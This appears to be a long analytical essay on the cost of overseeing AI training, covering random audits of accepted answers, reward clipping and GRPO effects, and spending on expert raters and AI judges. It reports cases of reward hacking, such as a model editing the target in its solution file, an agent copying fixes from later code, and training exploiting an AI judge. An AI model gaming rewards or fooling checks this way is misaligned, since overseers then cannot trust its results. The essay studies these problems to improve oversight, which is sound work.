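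Collecting more of the checker's verdicts would not have exposed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are hacks. If the checker is the same in both, training produces the same records, so no method that uses only those records can tell the worlds apart. Telling them apart requires some outside information about correctness, so the checking rate cannot be zero.

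Moya and colleagues did not need to check every accepted answer. They checked accepted answers at random against the truth, and adjusted each update to counter the hacks they found without slowing the growth in accepted answers. The model got 95.2% of test prompts right when they checked a quarter of the accepted answers, compared with 97.2% when they checked all of them.

A learned predictor of approval is subject to the same drift, so it needs new checks as the agent changes. If those changes require 100 fresh estimates during a run, measuring a hack that appears in 1% of attempts takes 110,000 checks in total instead of 1,100. However, a hack becomes easier to find as it becomes more common. Random checks may miss it when it appears in one attempt in 10,000, but they will probably catch it well before it appears in most attempts, which is good enough if each hack does little harm.

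### When developers limit the penalty

Christiano's correction relies on rare and very large penalties, which can make training unstable. Developers often clip rewards, replacing any value beyond some limit with the limit. In the example with a 1% checking rate, clipping at −10 turns the −99 into −10. The hack's average reward is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89 instead of 0, so hacking earns almost as much reward as honest success. To keep the average at 0 with that limit, the developer would have to check at least one attempt in eleven.

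GRPO, a common training algorithm, has a similar effect. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. It often then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. One enormous penalty increases the standard deviation so much that this division shrinks the penalty. In a group of eight, a penalty of −99 or −9,999 becomes about −2.5. The other seven attempts each get about +0.35, including any hacks that nobody checked.

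Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested the correction on a language model with three billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers into a target value, and it could cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. At the start, about a quarter of its attempts were hacks. The researchers checked a random 28% of the attempts that passed the cheap test and divided each correction by 0.28. With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, 19% of attempts were still hacks late in training, but without that division the share fell below 1% in all three runs.

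Even then, the correction worked only because Li and colleagues gave a caught hack a lower target reward than an honest failure. In a run where both had the same target, about 15% of attempts were still hacks late in training. Equal rewards give the model little reason to stop cheating on problems it cannot solve honestly. An overseer who recognised the cheating would plausibly rate it below an honest failure anyway, but a developer who takes A from a simple pass-or-fail check would have to add the penalty.

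Because of the noise, the models trained with random checks and large corrections also scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on new problems than models trained with about the same number of better-chosen checks. So an unbiased reward can remove the hacks and still leave the developer with a weaker product.

### Choosing which attempts to check

A developer can get more from each check by checking more often where the cheap signal is likely to be wrong. To keep the expected reward equal to A, the developer then has to divide each correction by that attempt's chance of being checked.

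If a million attempts include 100 hacks, 10,000 random checks will find one hack on average, and the resulting estimate of the total number of hacks will have a standard error of about 99. Suppose an automatic filter flags 10,000 attempts as suspicious, including 90 of the hacks. If the developer splits the same 10,000 checks evenly between flagged and unflagged attempts, the standard error falls to about 45. Reaching that precision with random checks alone would take about 46,000 checks.

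Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ten hacks that the filter missed. If the developer stopped checking unflagged attempts because those checks rarely find anything, those ten hacks would always earn the full reward, and training would teach the agent to hack in ways that the filter does not flag.

Random checks can also miss a small error with large consequences. Christiano gives the example of an AI that must determine whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. The trainer asks it about each half of the range, tests the answers for consistency, picks one half at random and repeats this until one number is left, which a person checks. If the AI is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its final answer is wrong, but the process has a 7,999 in 8,000 chance of missing the mistake. He concludes that trainers need a way to focus on the cases most likely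 to surprise the learner.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) take this further for settings where a single action could be catastrophic. They propose adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail and developers train the model on them. This can find failures that would almost never appear in a random sample, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

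Li and colleagues used a simpler rule, first checking the groups in which only a few attempts passed the cheap test. GRPO pushes the model strongly towards each passing attempt in such a group, so an undetected hack does the most damage there. On the number puzzles, this rule came within about two percentage points of the accuracy from checking every passing attempt, using 28% as many checks. In a second test, on programming problems, it reduced hacking to almost nothing, while checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and no scaling up, left 36–52% of attempts as hacks.

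The rule has a limit, since hacking rose from under 0.3% to more than 40% when Li and colleagues cut checks on the programming problems from 20% of passing attempts to 10%. Two methods that enlarged the corrections to compensate for the missing checks brought hacking back below 1%, in one run each. These results support Christiano's idea of enlarging the correction as checks become rarer, as long as the developer applies it after GRPO has standardised the rewards.

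These checking rates are far too high for an expensive overseer. If half of all attempts pass the cheap test, checking 10% of those at k = 300 gives an overhead of 1,500%. But each run had only about 10,000 attempts, and on the number puzzles one method used only about 1,500 checks during training. If about 1,500 checks were also enough for ten million attempts, the overhead would be 4.5%. Nobody has shown that they would be enough, and the strong checks in these experiments were cheap programs that the researchers treated as reliable.

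### Lessons from survey statistics

Statisticians have studied the closely related problem of estimating an average from many cheap predictions and a few expensive human labels. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) describes a family of methods that give unbiased estimates, potentially with less noise than the labels alone. One of them, prediction-powered inference, averages the AI's predictions over all cases, then adds the average difference (label minus prediction) over the labelled cases. Averaging Christiano's corrected rewards over many attempts gives essentially the same estimate.

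Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, ask how a company should divide a labelling budget among many such tasks. Let w be a task's importance, c the cost of a label, and D the variance that remains in the human answers after the best use of the AI's prediction. The number of labels for each task should then be proportional to

√(w × D / c).

A task whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many, other things being equal. In the paper's survey of 68 questions, D ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so the hardest question should get about three times as many labels as the easiest. A company does not know D in advance, so the paper's method estimates it from the labels as they arrive and favours questions that may still turn out to be hard.

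In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On the real survey, which had more than 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5% compared with an equal split, and at most 6.9% compared with the usual practice of splitting the labels equally and ignoring the AI's predictions. These savings are small compared with replacing 99% of an overseer's judgements. Survey answers may be an unusually hard case, because people hold different opinions and contradict themselves, whereas careful reviewers of the same hack should mostly agree.

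Buying too few expensive labels can also be a false economy. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives an example with 1,000 AI-scored prompts and 50 expensive labels, where about 90% of the uncertainty came from having so few labels. Its rule is that the share of the budget spent on expensive labels should equal the share of the uncertainty that comes from them. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) warns that when labels are few, estimating how much weight to give the cheap scores can itself add substantial variability.

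Developers can combine a nearly free signal with occasional full reviews. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a way to spread a budget over several sources that differ in cost and accuracy, relying more on the expensive ones as the budget grows. In training, a cheap signal could score every attempt, an AI judge could correct it on 1% of them, and the amplified overseer could correct the AI judge on 0.01%. If the AI judge costs as much as three attempts and the overseer as much as 300, each adds 3% to the cost of training, and the expected reward is still the overseer's rating. The noise in the reward stays manageable only if the AI judge seldom disagrees with the overseer, including on attempts that training has made more common because the judge overrates them.

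## The case that developers have commercial reasons to pay for good judgement

A developer that trains on a poor reward saves money on judgement but still pays for the computation, and then has to sell a model that learned the wrong thing. Better judgement can therefore pay for itself. To the extent that it does, competition raises h, the overhead developers will accept, because a company that skimps on judgement ends up with a worse model than its rivals.

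Training on ratings of chatbot answers can teach a model to flatter users instead of checking facts. Hiring experts as raters often just makes the answers sound more expert, according to *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge. A model that passes the bar exam but invents court cases is of little use to a law firm, so AI companies now also pay thousands of lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write detailed rubrics.

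### When computation costs more than the task

Mechanize, a startup that sells training tasks to AI companies, has quantified this argument, and it stands to profit if customers accept its figures. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) describes a choice that developers face in reinforcement learning (RL), where each task comes with a grader, usually an automatic one. A developer can buy many tasks that software or low-paid contractors produce cheaply, or fewer tasks that specialists build by hand. The cheap tasks are less varied and give a weaker reward signal.

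Erdil and colleagues expected an attempt at a task to reach about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They valued these at $15 per million, the price customers then paid for output from xAI's model Grok 4, so an attempt costs $7.50. If the model makes 64 attempts at each task in a training run, the computation costs $480 per task, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs.

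The table uses these figures to compare a $100 task with a $1,000 task. The last column shows how many times as much the model must learn from the $1,000 task to make that task the better buy.

| Tokens per attempt | Computation per task | Total with a $100 task | Total with a $1,000 task | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $96 | $196 | $1,096 | 5.6 times |
| 100,000 | $480 | $580 | $1,480 | 2.6 times |
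| 500,000 | $2,400 | $2,500 | $3,400 | 1.4 times |

The first row matches an older set of programming problems, the second the leading tasks of August 2025, and the third Mechanize's forecast for a year later. As attempts get longer, a task's quality matters more and its price less. Erdil and colleagues predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, and that the price would rise in proportion to the computation.

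That prediction assumes that a large amount of computation is mostly wasted if it is spent on poor tasks. Erdil and colleagues do not measure how much more a model learns from a better task. If a model learns only 1.2 times as much from a $1,000 task as from a $100 one, the developer should keep buying the cheaper tasks, even in the case shown in the last row.

The price of $15 per million tokens also includes the seller's profit. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If a developer can produce the tokens for 15% of their price, the $2,400 falls to $360, and the expensive task has to be 3.0 times as good. The full price is the right measure only if the developer could have sold the computation. Anthropic apparently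 could, since it told investors that customers want more than its computers can supply.

Mechanize's figures also suggest that developers have more commercial reason to pay for graders that an expert builds once than for an overseer who examines what the agent actually did. If a company matched the $2,400 of computation with $2,400 of judgement, an overhead of 100%, it could afford to review only one of the 320 attempts at the task, because Christiano's review with three hundred queries would cost at least $2,250. If it spent the money on a reusable grader instead, it could grade every attempt for $7.50 each.

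Longer attempts make human review cheaper relative to the attempts themselves. A $100 review costs as much as 333 attempts of 20,000 tokens, but only as much as 13 attempts of 500,000 tokens. The advantage disappears if review time grows in proportion to the attempt's length.

### What buyers ask for

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about this market. The suppliers sell tasks and environments, which are real or simulated software for an agent to practise in. Most tasks cost less than Mechanize had predicted, though the top of the usual range, $2,000, was close to its prediction.

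The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. For example, an agent that has to fix a bug may find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. It then passes the tests without learning to program, and the developer has paid for attempts that taught it to look up answers. One founder said that checking a grader for such loopholes takes many rounds of revision.

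Buyers also want tasks that the model solves some of the time, because the training algorithm has nothing to compare if every attempt gets the same score. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so some suppliers ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. Supervising experts is apparently harder for suppliers than finding them. One researcher worried about contractors who secretly have a language model do their work.

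Many of the interviewees sell tasks or environments, so they have reason to stress quality. But the researchers who buy from them made the same complaints about hacking, and buyers gain nothing by exaggerating the problem. The interviews are good evidence that developers pay for graders that are harder to fool, but weaker evidence about work that a program cannot assess. One researcher pointed out that among the many solutions that pass a set of software tests, some are much better engineered than others.

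### How much companies spend

*Feeding the machine* estimates, from rough figures given by investors and people in the industry, that AI companies spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025. About five companies accounted for most of that. Slator's *Global Data-for-AI Market Expected to Soar to $21.5 Billion by 2031* (2026) puts the whole market at only $9.3 billion in 2026, even though it includes licensed datasets, software platforms and customers of every kind. Slator's figure may be lower partly because it counts only purchases from outside suppliers, while some AI companies do this work themselves. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI were building their own teams. Annual spending on the order of $10 billion is plausible, but nobody has a precise figure.

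The accounts of Mercor, a large supplier of experts, are firmer evidence for one part of the market. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a financial document that The Information obtained. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue on to the experts. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that investors had put in another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody, who runs Mercor, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has an interest in investors believing this, but customers are evidently still buying more.

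In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compare the estimated 2024 revenue of data suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox with the estimated cost of computation for the final training runs of six models released that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By these estimates, the data cost about 3.1 times as much as the computation.

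The two figures in this ratio cover different activities. The suppliers' revenue includes work for other customers, for other models and for research that never led to a product, while the computing cost excludes experiments and failed runs. Scale reportedly earned $870 million in 2024 and Surge more than $1 billion. Using only those two revenues, a ratio of 3.1 implies that the six final runs cost roughly $600 million. Anthropic alone spent at least an estimated $1.2 billion on computation for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025. The revenue figures are also uncertain, since Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion.

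Among the individual models Zhu and Kang examine, MiniMax-M1 needed $500,000 of computation and about 140,000 training samples. At $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computation. The $100 is an assumption about what a person would charge, and developers can obtain many samples without paying a person for each one. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, and describe software that automatically turns old code changes and their tests into new tasks.

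Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that AI companies spend little on expert data compared with what they spend on researchers and especially on computation for experiments. He estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having experts make or label individual pieces of data, with no limit on research into better ways of producing data.

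Greenblatt thinks training environments have improved mainly because AI has become better at helping build them. He also expects skills to transfer between fields. Anthropic does not seem to employ large numbers of mathematicians and security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving at mathematics and security. The 25% is his own judgement, not a calculation. If five companies do spend about $2 billion each, his limit would cut that spending by 95%, so he must think most of it buys little progress. A company might still pay a great deal to avoid falling even 10% behind its rivals.

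Anthropic's financial disclosures before it went public in November 2026 support Greenblatt's view that expert data costs much less than computation. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that spending on computation and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Greenblatt's limit would allow $75 million for expert data over the same period, or 0.4% of that total.

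Even the largest plan for buying environments was small compared with spending on computation. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025, according to a report in The Information cited by Barber and Denain. In the first half of 2026, it spent at least an estimated $5.93 billion on computation for training, research and internal use, or about $11.9 billion a year, so the environments would add about 8%. Data would cost Anthropic more than all of this computation only if the company alone spent more than Slator's estimate for the entire market. OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), so $2 billion of data would have been about a tenth of that spending.

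Zhu and Kang can be roughly right about final training runs while Greenblatt is right about companies as a whole. The company's whole budget matters more for oversight, and it leaves a lot of room for spending on reviews. If all of the $11.9 billion paid for training attempts, another $1 billion a year would let Anthropic carefully review about one attempt in 3,600 at k = 300. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could afford these reviews if it thought them worth buying.

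### What customers and investors notice

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year. These customers can switch to another developer if an agent damages their systems. Ordinary users can also make a company change course, as they did when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

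Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risks to the business. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the first is that its models have behaved in misaligned ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions nobody asked for. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list does not show how much Anthropic will pay to reduce them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He notes that Anthropic also told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI.

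Customers punish only the faults they find. An accountant who sees wrong numbers in a spreadsheet can cancel the subscription. If an agent hides a mistake so well that nobody discovers it, the developer loses no sales. The developer also loses no sales over a tendency that would become dangerous only in a much more capable model, or over harm to people who are not customers. An amplified overseer is supposed to catch exactly these problems, but catching them earns the developer the least.

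### Paying for capability and paying for oversight

Much of the money that AI companies spend on expert data strengthens the agent but not its overseer. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes the work of mathematicians who write problems for AI training. Other mathematicians have to approve each problem and its answer, and the problem's writer earns nothing if the model solves it quickly, so the pay rewards difficulty. A program that has the right answer can check the agent's final result even when the agent is better at mathematics, but it cannot detect whether the agent reasoned honestly or found the answer somewhere.

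Replicas of websites contribute even less to oversight. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them so that its agents can practise ordering food or filling in forms. An agent can act in a replica, but the developer still needs a way to judge its actions.

Graders that resist hacking partly serve both purposes. If a supplier stops the agent from looking up later versions of the code, the cheap reward R moves closer to deliberated approval A, and the developer needs fewer expensive checks to correct the remaining difference. But buyers consider a grader sound if a high reward means that the agent completed the task, while the amplified-overseer condition also covers how the agent completed it. A test suite that can't be fooled will still give full reward to an agent that fixes the bug but also copies the customer's passwords, unless somebody wrote a test for that.

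Experts put real deliberation into a rubric, but they do it before the agent answers. In an example from OpenAI's medical benchmark, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour. The model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. An AI judge can apply such a list to any number of answers. But if an answer meets every criterion and includes a dangerous suggestion that the doctor who wrote the list did not foresee, the list alone gives the judge no reason to mark it down. Rubrics are more useful for oversight if experts also read a random sample of the graded answers and revise the criteria when they find something wrong.

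Kourabi and Patel report that some contractors already grade the model's own solutions and explain its errors. Of these purchases, this is the most like Hugh's reviews. It improves the product and can satisfy the amplified-overseer condition if the reviewers get as much time and help as Hugh does. Greenblatt thinks most labelling depends on generally decent judgement rather than on knowing more than the AI, which suggests that few of today's contractors are stronger overseers in Christiano's sense.

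Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want tools that let researchers inspect an agent's steps, change them and give feedback. A developer might buy such tools to find out why a coding agent keeps failing, and a reviewer could also use them to see how an agent completed a task.

Competition can also lead companies back to training on signals that cost little to collect. Kourabi and Patel say that Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, can train competitive models on carefully selected data from their users, despite having far less money than the largest AI companies. Those data show what programmers accept in their daily work, so training on them can make the product better at pleasing programmers even if nobody reviews the accepted code for faults that its users missed.

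## What a judgement costs, how long it takes and how many are needed

A programmer who accepts a suggestion in Cursor judges it in a few seconds, and Cursor pays nothing for the judgement. A psychiatrist who assesses a model's clinical answers for Mercor can earn up to $350 an hour, according to Emarat Al Youm's *تدريب" الذكاء الاصطناعي و"زرع المعلومات في رأسه* (2026). The total cost depends on the hourly rate, how long each judgement takes and how many the developer needs.

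### The price of one judgement

Mercor has published several averages for what it pays experts. In January 2026 it claimed an average of $86 an hour on its website (Fortune, 2026). By September its page for experts listed $111, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, although Emarat Al Youm put the average at about $105 that month. In November Mercor's front page showed an average contracted rate of $90. Foody, who runs the company, has put the average at about $125. Thirty minutes of an expert's time costs $55.50 at $111 an hour, $43 at the lowest of these averages and $62.50 at the highest, so the differences matter little for a rough estimate.

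Pay varies much more between fields. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites offers of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects job advertisements, found a median of $90 for mathematics and science jobs open to US residents on 4 December 2026. The median for law, medicine and finance was $24 at one company and $300 at another.

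Advertised rates can exceed what people earn for judging. The mathematician in Reboot's account signed up for $50 an hour, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's questions, the part of his work that resembled oversight, and these paid $25.

The developer also pays the supplier's share. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's revenue, so the developer pays $159 to $185 for an hour that earns the expert $111.

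People without special expertise cost much less. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts entry-level work, such as ranking a model's answers by quality, at $12 to $25 an hour in early 2026. At those rates, a three-minute comparison costs between 60 cents and $1.25.

AI judges cost even less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per 1,000 checks, each of one answer against one criterion. At those prices, grading an answer against a rubric of twelve criteria costs between 0.4 and 5 cents. A specialised "decision model" cost about one cent per 1,000 checks.

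Those prices are for fairly short texts. A judge of an agent's work may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens to reach a decision. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prices a small open model at $0.04 per million tokens read and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini at $0.25. Reading a 500,000-token attempt once would cost 2 cents with the first and 12.5 cents with the second. A judge built on a large commercial model, which can investigate the attempt on its own, cost hundreds of times as much as the small judge that Wan and colleagues built.

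Even an ordinary program that checks results costs more than it seems to. Wan and colleagues point out that a checker for computer tasks needs separate code for each application, and that this code can stop working when the application changes. Even if the code still works, the stored answer can go out of date, for example when the task is to find a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one. Suppliers charge $200 to $2,000 for a task with its grader, according to Barber and Denain. That is $3 to $31 per attempt if the developer runs 64 attempts, though the price includes writing the task, and the cost per attempt falls if the developer reuses it.

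Experts are expensive mainly because they are slow. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, asked people from the relevant occupation to compare unlabelled pieces of work, such as one by a person and one by a model. They read the request and its reference files, ranked the results and justified their choices in detail. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, which would cost more than $111 at Mercor's hourly rate.

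The table puts these prices together. The times marked "assumed" are illustrative. In the rows with AI help, each query costs $7.50, the earlier estimate for an attempt of 500,000 tokens.

| Kind of judgement | Time | Cost | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's click | Seconds | Almost nothing | The user is not paid |
| AI judge with twelve criteria | Seconds | 0.4–5 cents | *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* |
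| General rater | 3 minutes (assumed) | $0.60–1.25 | Hourly pay from Mercor |
| Expert with one AI critic | 10 minutes (assumed) | $26 | $111 an hour and one query |
| Expert alone, short review | 30 minutes (assumed) | $56 | $111 an hour, from Dagens PS |
| Expert alone, professional work | Over 1 hour | Over $111 | Time from *GDPval* |
| Debate between two AIs before an expert | 1 hour (assumed) | $186 | $111 an hour and ten queries |
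| Panel of three experts | 1 hour each (assumed) | $333 | $111 an hour |
| Expert with 300 AI queries | 3 hours (assumed) | $2,583 | Christiano's example, at $111 an hour |

AI help appears at both ends of the expert rows because developers can use it for two purposes. An AI critic can make a judgement cheaper by saving the expert time, but a judgement costs far more when the expert uses AI assistants to find out everything the agent knows, as Hugh does.

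In the last row, 87% of the money goes to the assistants and 13% to the expert. Cheaper computation would therefore reduce the cost of a strong overseer much more than lower wages would. If each query used 20,000 tokens and cost 30 cents, the whole review would cost $423, most of it wages.

Developers can also reserve expensive review for doubtful cases. Wan and colleagues did this when they built a test set of computer tasks. One person labelled every attempt and checked each label twice. An AI then flagged 51 labels as suspicious, and two other people reviewed each of those. They corrected 12 labels and discarded 7 cases on which they still disagreed. This took 102 reviews, whereas reviewing the whole set the same way would have taken more than 500. No second person checked the labels that the AI did not flag.

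### How many attempts there are to judge

Academic experiments are small. Wan and colleagues trained agents to operate a web browser, presentation software and an operating system. A run had 75 updates, and for each update the agent made eight attempts at each of eight tasks, for a total of 4,800 graded attempts in roughly a day. Li and colleagues' runs had about twice as many graded attempts.

Companies train on far more tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks for V3.2. If the model tried each task 64 times, the number Mechanize assumed, it would make 1.6 million attempts. Using 64 attempts per task seems realistic, because buyers told Barber and Denain that they want tasks a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. With 128 attempts per task, the total for DeepSeek's coding tasks alone would be 3.2 million.

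The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, enough for 32 million attempts at 64 per task. At $200 each, it would buy 5 million tasks, enough for 320 million attempts. The true number of tasks is probably lower, because some of the money pays for the simulated software. Barber and Denain heard of replicas of complex products such as Slack that cost around $300,000, and of exclusive contracts that cost four to five times the normal price. Ten million attempts is therefore a plausible size for a large training programme, and possibly a low one for the richest companies.

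An overseer who rates individual actions, as Christiano originally proposed, must make more judgements than one who rates whole attempts. Wan and colleagues' test set contains 5,634 labelled steps in 278 attempts, about 20 per attempt. Ten million such attempts would contain about 200 million steps. A reviewer who has already read the whole attempt can rate its steps fairly quickly, but computer tasks have grown from tens of steps to hundreds.

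People can make very few of the judgements themselves. To build an AI judge called SeekJudge, Wan and colleagues started with about 20 attempts that a person had scored in detail, and used them to refine the written criteria for success. Larger AI models then applied the criteria to about 11,000 attempts, and a small model learned to imitate their judgements.

Agents trained on SeekJudge's scores scored an average of 3.3 percentage points higher on new tasks than agents trained with the usual checking programs. The human judgements cost almost nothing because there were so few. But the small model learned to judge from other AIs, and twenty examples are unlikely to make those AIs judge subtle misbehaviour as an amplified overseer would.

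In the same experiments, training exploited one of the AI judges. During training with CUAJudge, an earlier design, the share of attempts that the judge accepted rose by 30.1 percentage points, while the share that passed the checking program rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the two figures were 13.7 and 9.5. Some of the gap between judge and program may come from the program's mistakes. On another set of about 1,000 attempts, a person reviewed the 71 cases where a strong AI judge and the program disagreed, and agreed with the AI in 48. But such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap for CUAJudge, because the same program checked the SeekJudge run, where the gap was much smaller.

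### An illustration with ten million attempts

Suppose a developer trains an agent on ten million attempts, and an expert needs 30 minutes to judge each one. Judging them all would take 5 million hours, which is a year's work for 2,500 people at 2,000 hours each. At $111 an hour, the work would cost $555 million.

An AI judge at 5 cents per attempt would cost $500,000. Experts could instead judge a random 0.1% of the attempts for $555,000. The table compares these options with the cost of making the attempts, at $7.50 each for long attempts and 30 cents each for short ones. It also includes the 1,100 and 110,000 checks calculated earlier for hacks that occur in 1% and 0.01% of attempts.

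| Who judges | Judgements | Cost | Overhead, long attempts | Overhead, short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, every attempt | 10,000,000 | $555 million | 740% | 18,500% |
| Experts, for a hack in 0.01% of attempts | 110,000 | $6.1 million | 8.1% | 204% |
| Experts, 0.1% of attempts | 10,000 | $555,000 | 0.7% | 19% |
| AI judge, every attempt | 10,000,000 | $500,000 | 0.7% | 17% |
| Experts, for a hack in 1% of attempts | 1,100 | $61,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

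No developer would pay for the option in the first row. The options in the other rows are affordable when attempts are long, and occasional expert checks cost about as much as an AI judge that grades everything. The choice is harder for a developer who trains on short attempts, because the same half hour of expert time costs much more than 30 cents of computation.

The long-attempt figures use the retail price of computation. If the developer can produce the tokens for only 15% of that price, every overhead in that column is 6.7 times as high, and the 110,000 checks add 54%. The supplier's share raises the cost of the experts by another 40–70%.

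The total number of experts also rules out judging every attempt, but not checking a sample. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). All of them together would need about 139 days to judge every attempt in a single developer's training, but only a day and a half to make the 110,000 checks. Foody says that AI companies already want three to four times as much work as Mercor can supply, so even a modest sample could be hard to staff in a field with few specialists.

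One unaided expert working for thirty minutes may not count as an amplified overseer. If each check were the $2,583 review instead, the 1,100 checks would cost $2.8 million, or 3.8% of the cost of computation for long attempts. The 110,000 checks would cost $284 million, or 379% of that cost. A developer could therefore pay for a very strong overseer to look for common hacks, but not to look for rare ones by random sampling alone.

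A model may also need fewer judgements as it learns. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor told reporters that the model learned from her corrections so quickly that it depended less on her within a few weeks. This is one person's impression of one skill, and a model may stop making the mistakes an expert notices while still making others.

### Waiting for the judgement

The model changes while developers wait for ratings. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers prefer ratings of answers from the model they are training, or from a closely related one, because different models tend to answer differently.

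Lambert says a typical contract delivers human ratings in weekly batches over about six weeks. Developers spend part of the first weeks clarifying the instructions, and they discard more of the early data because its quality is poor. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. They must book ratings in mathematics and programming weeks in advance, and can't simply postpone delivery if they turn out to need the ratings later than planned. A smaller contract costs about $500,000, and Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions on ratings that never contributed to a finished model.

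Some developers collect ratings repeatedly. Meta did so in 14 stages for its Llama 2 models, so that later ratings applied to newer versions. Developers can train on users' reactions much sooner. Cursor has completed a training cycle on its users' responses in about five hours, so about 200 such cycles would fit into a six-week contract.

Longer tasks lengthen the wait, because the reviewer has more to read and the decisive evidence may be anywhere in it. Wan and colleagues tested how extra material affects judgement, using 123 attempts that could each be judged from a single screenshot. They always showed an AI judge that screenshot. As they added others from the same attempt, the share of the judge's acceptances that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. Adding the same amount of meaningless image data did not have this effect, so the content of the other screenshots apparently distracted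 the judge.

SeekJudge avoids the problem by taking more steps. It first writes a short text summary of every action and its result. It then reads the summary, chooses a screenshot and asks a question about it, for up to eight rounds. The number of questions grows slowly with the length of the attempt, but SeekJudge must still summarise every action.

A human reviewer can also use a summary, but may miss whatever it leaves out. Without one, reading time might grow in proportion to the length of the attempt. If 20 steps take half an hour, 200 steps would then take five hours and cost $555 at Mercor's average hourly rate.

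Better scheduling can remove much of the delay an AI judge causes. Wan and colleagues timed each round of interaction while they trained an agent on SeekJudge's scores. When the judge started only after an attempt had ended, a round took 58.5 seconds on average. Of this, 18.3 seconds was overhead beyond the agent's and the software's own work, mostly waiting for the judge.

The researchers then let the judge write its summary while the agent was still working. When an agent clicks a button, its processors stand idle until the software responds, and the judge can use that time. Only the final questions had to wait until the attempt ended. This cut the overhead from 31% of a round's time to 16%, or 7.9 of 48.8 seconds.

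Human reviewers cannot match that. Wan and colleagues' runs each had 75 updates in roughly a day, with 64 attempts per update. Even with 64 experts on duty around the clock, a half-hour review before each update would add 37.5 hours and more than double the length of the run. The experts could start reading while the agent worked, but they could not give a verdict on an attempt until it ended.

Random checks do not have to delay training in this way, but how useful they are depends on how long the run lasts. A correction that takes three days can still help a three-month run, unless the agent has changed a great deal in the meantime, but it comes too late for a one-day run and can only improve the next one.

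### How much time raters get

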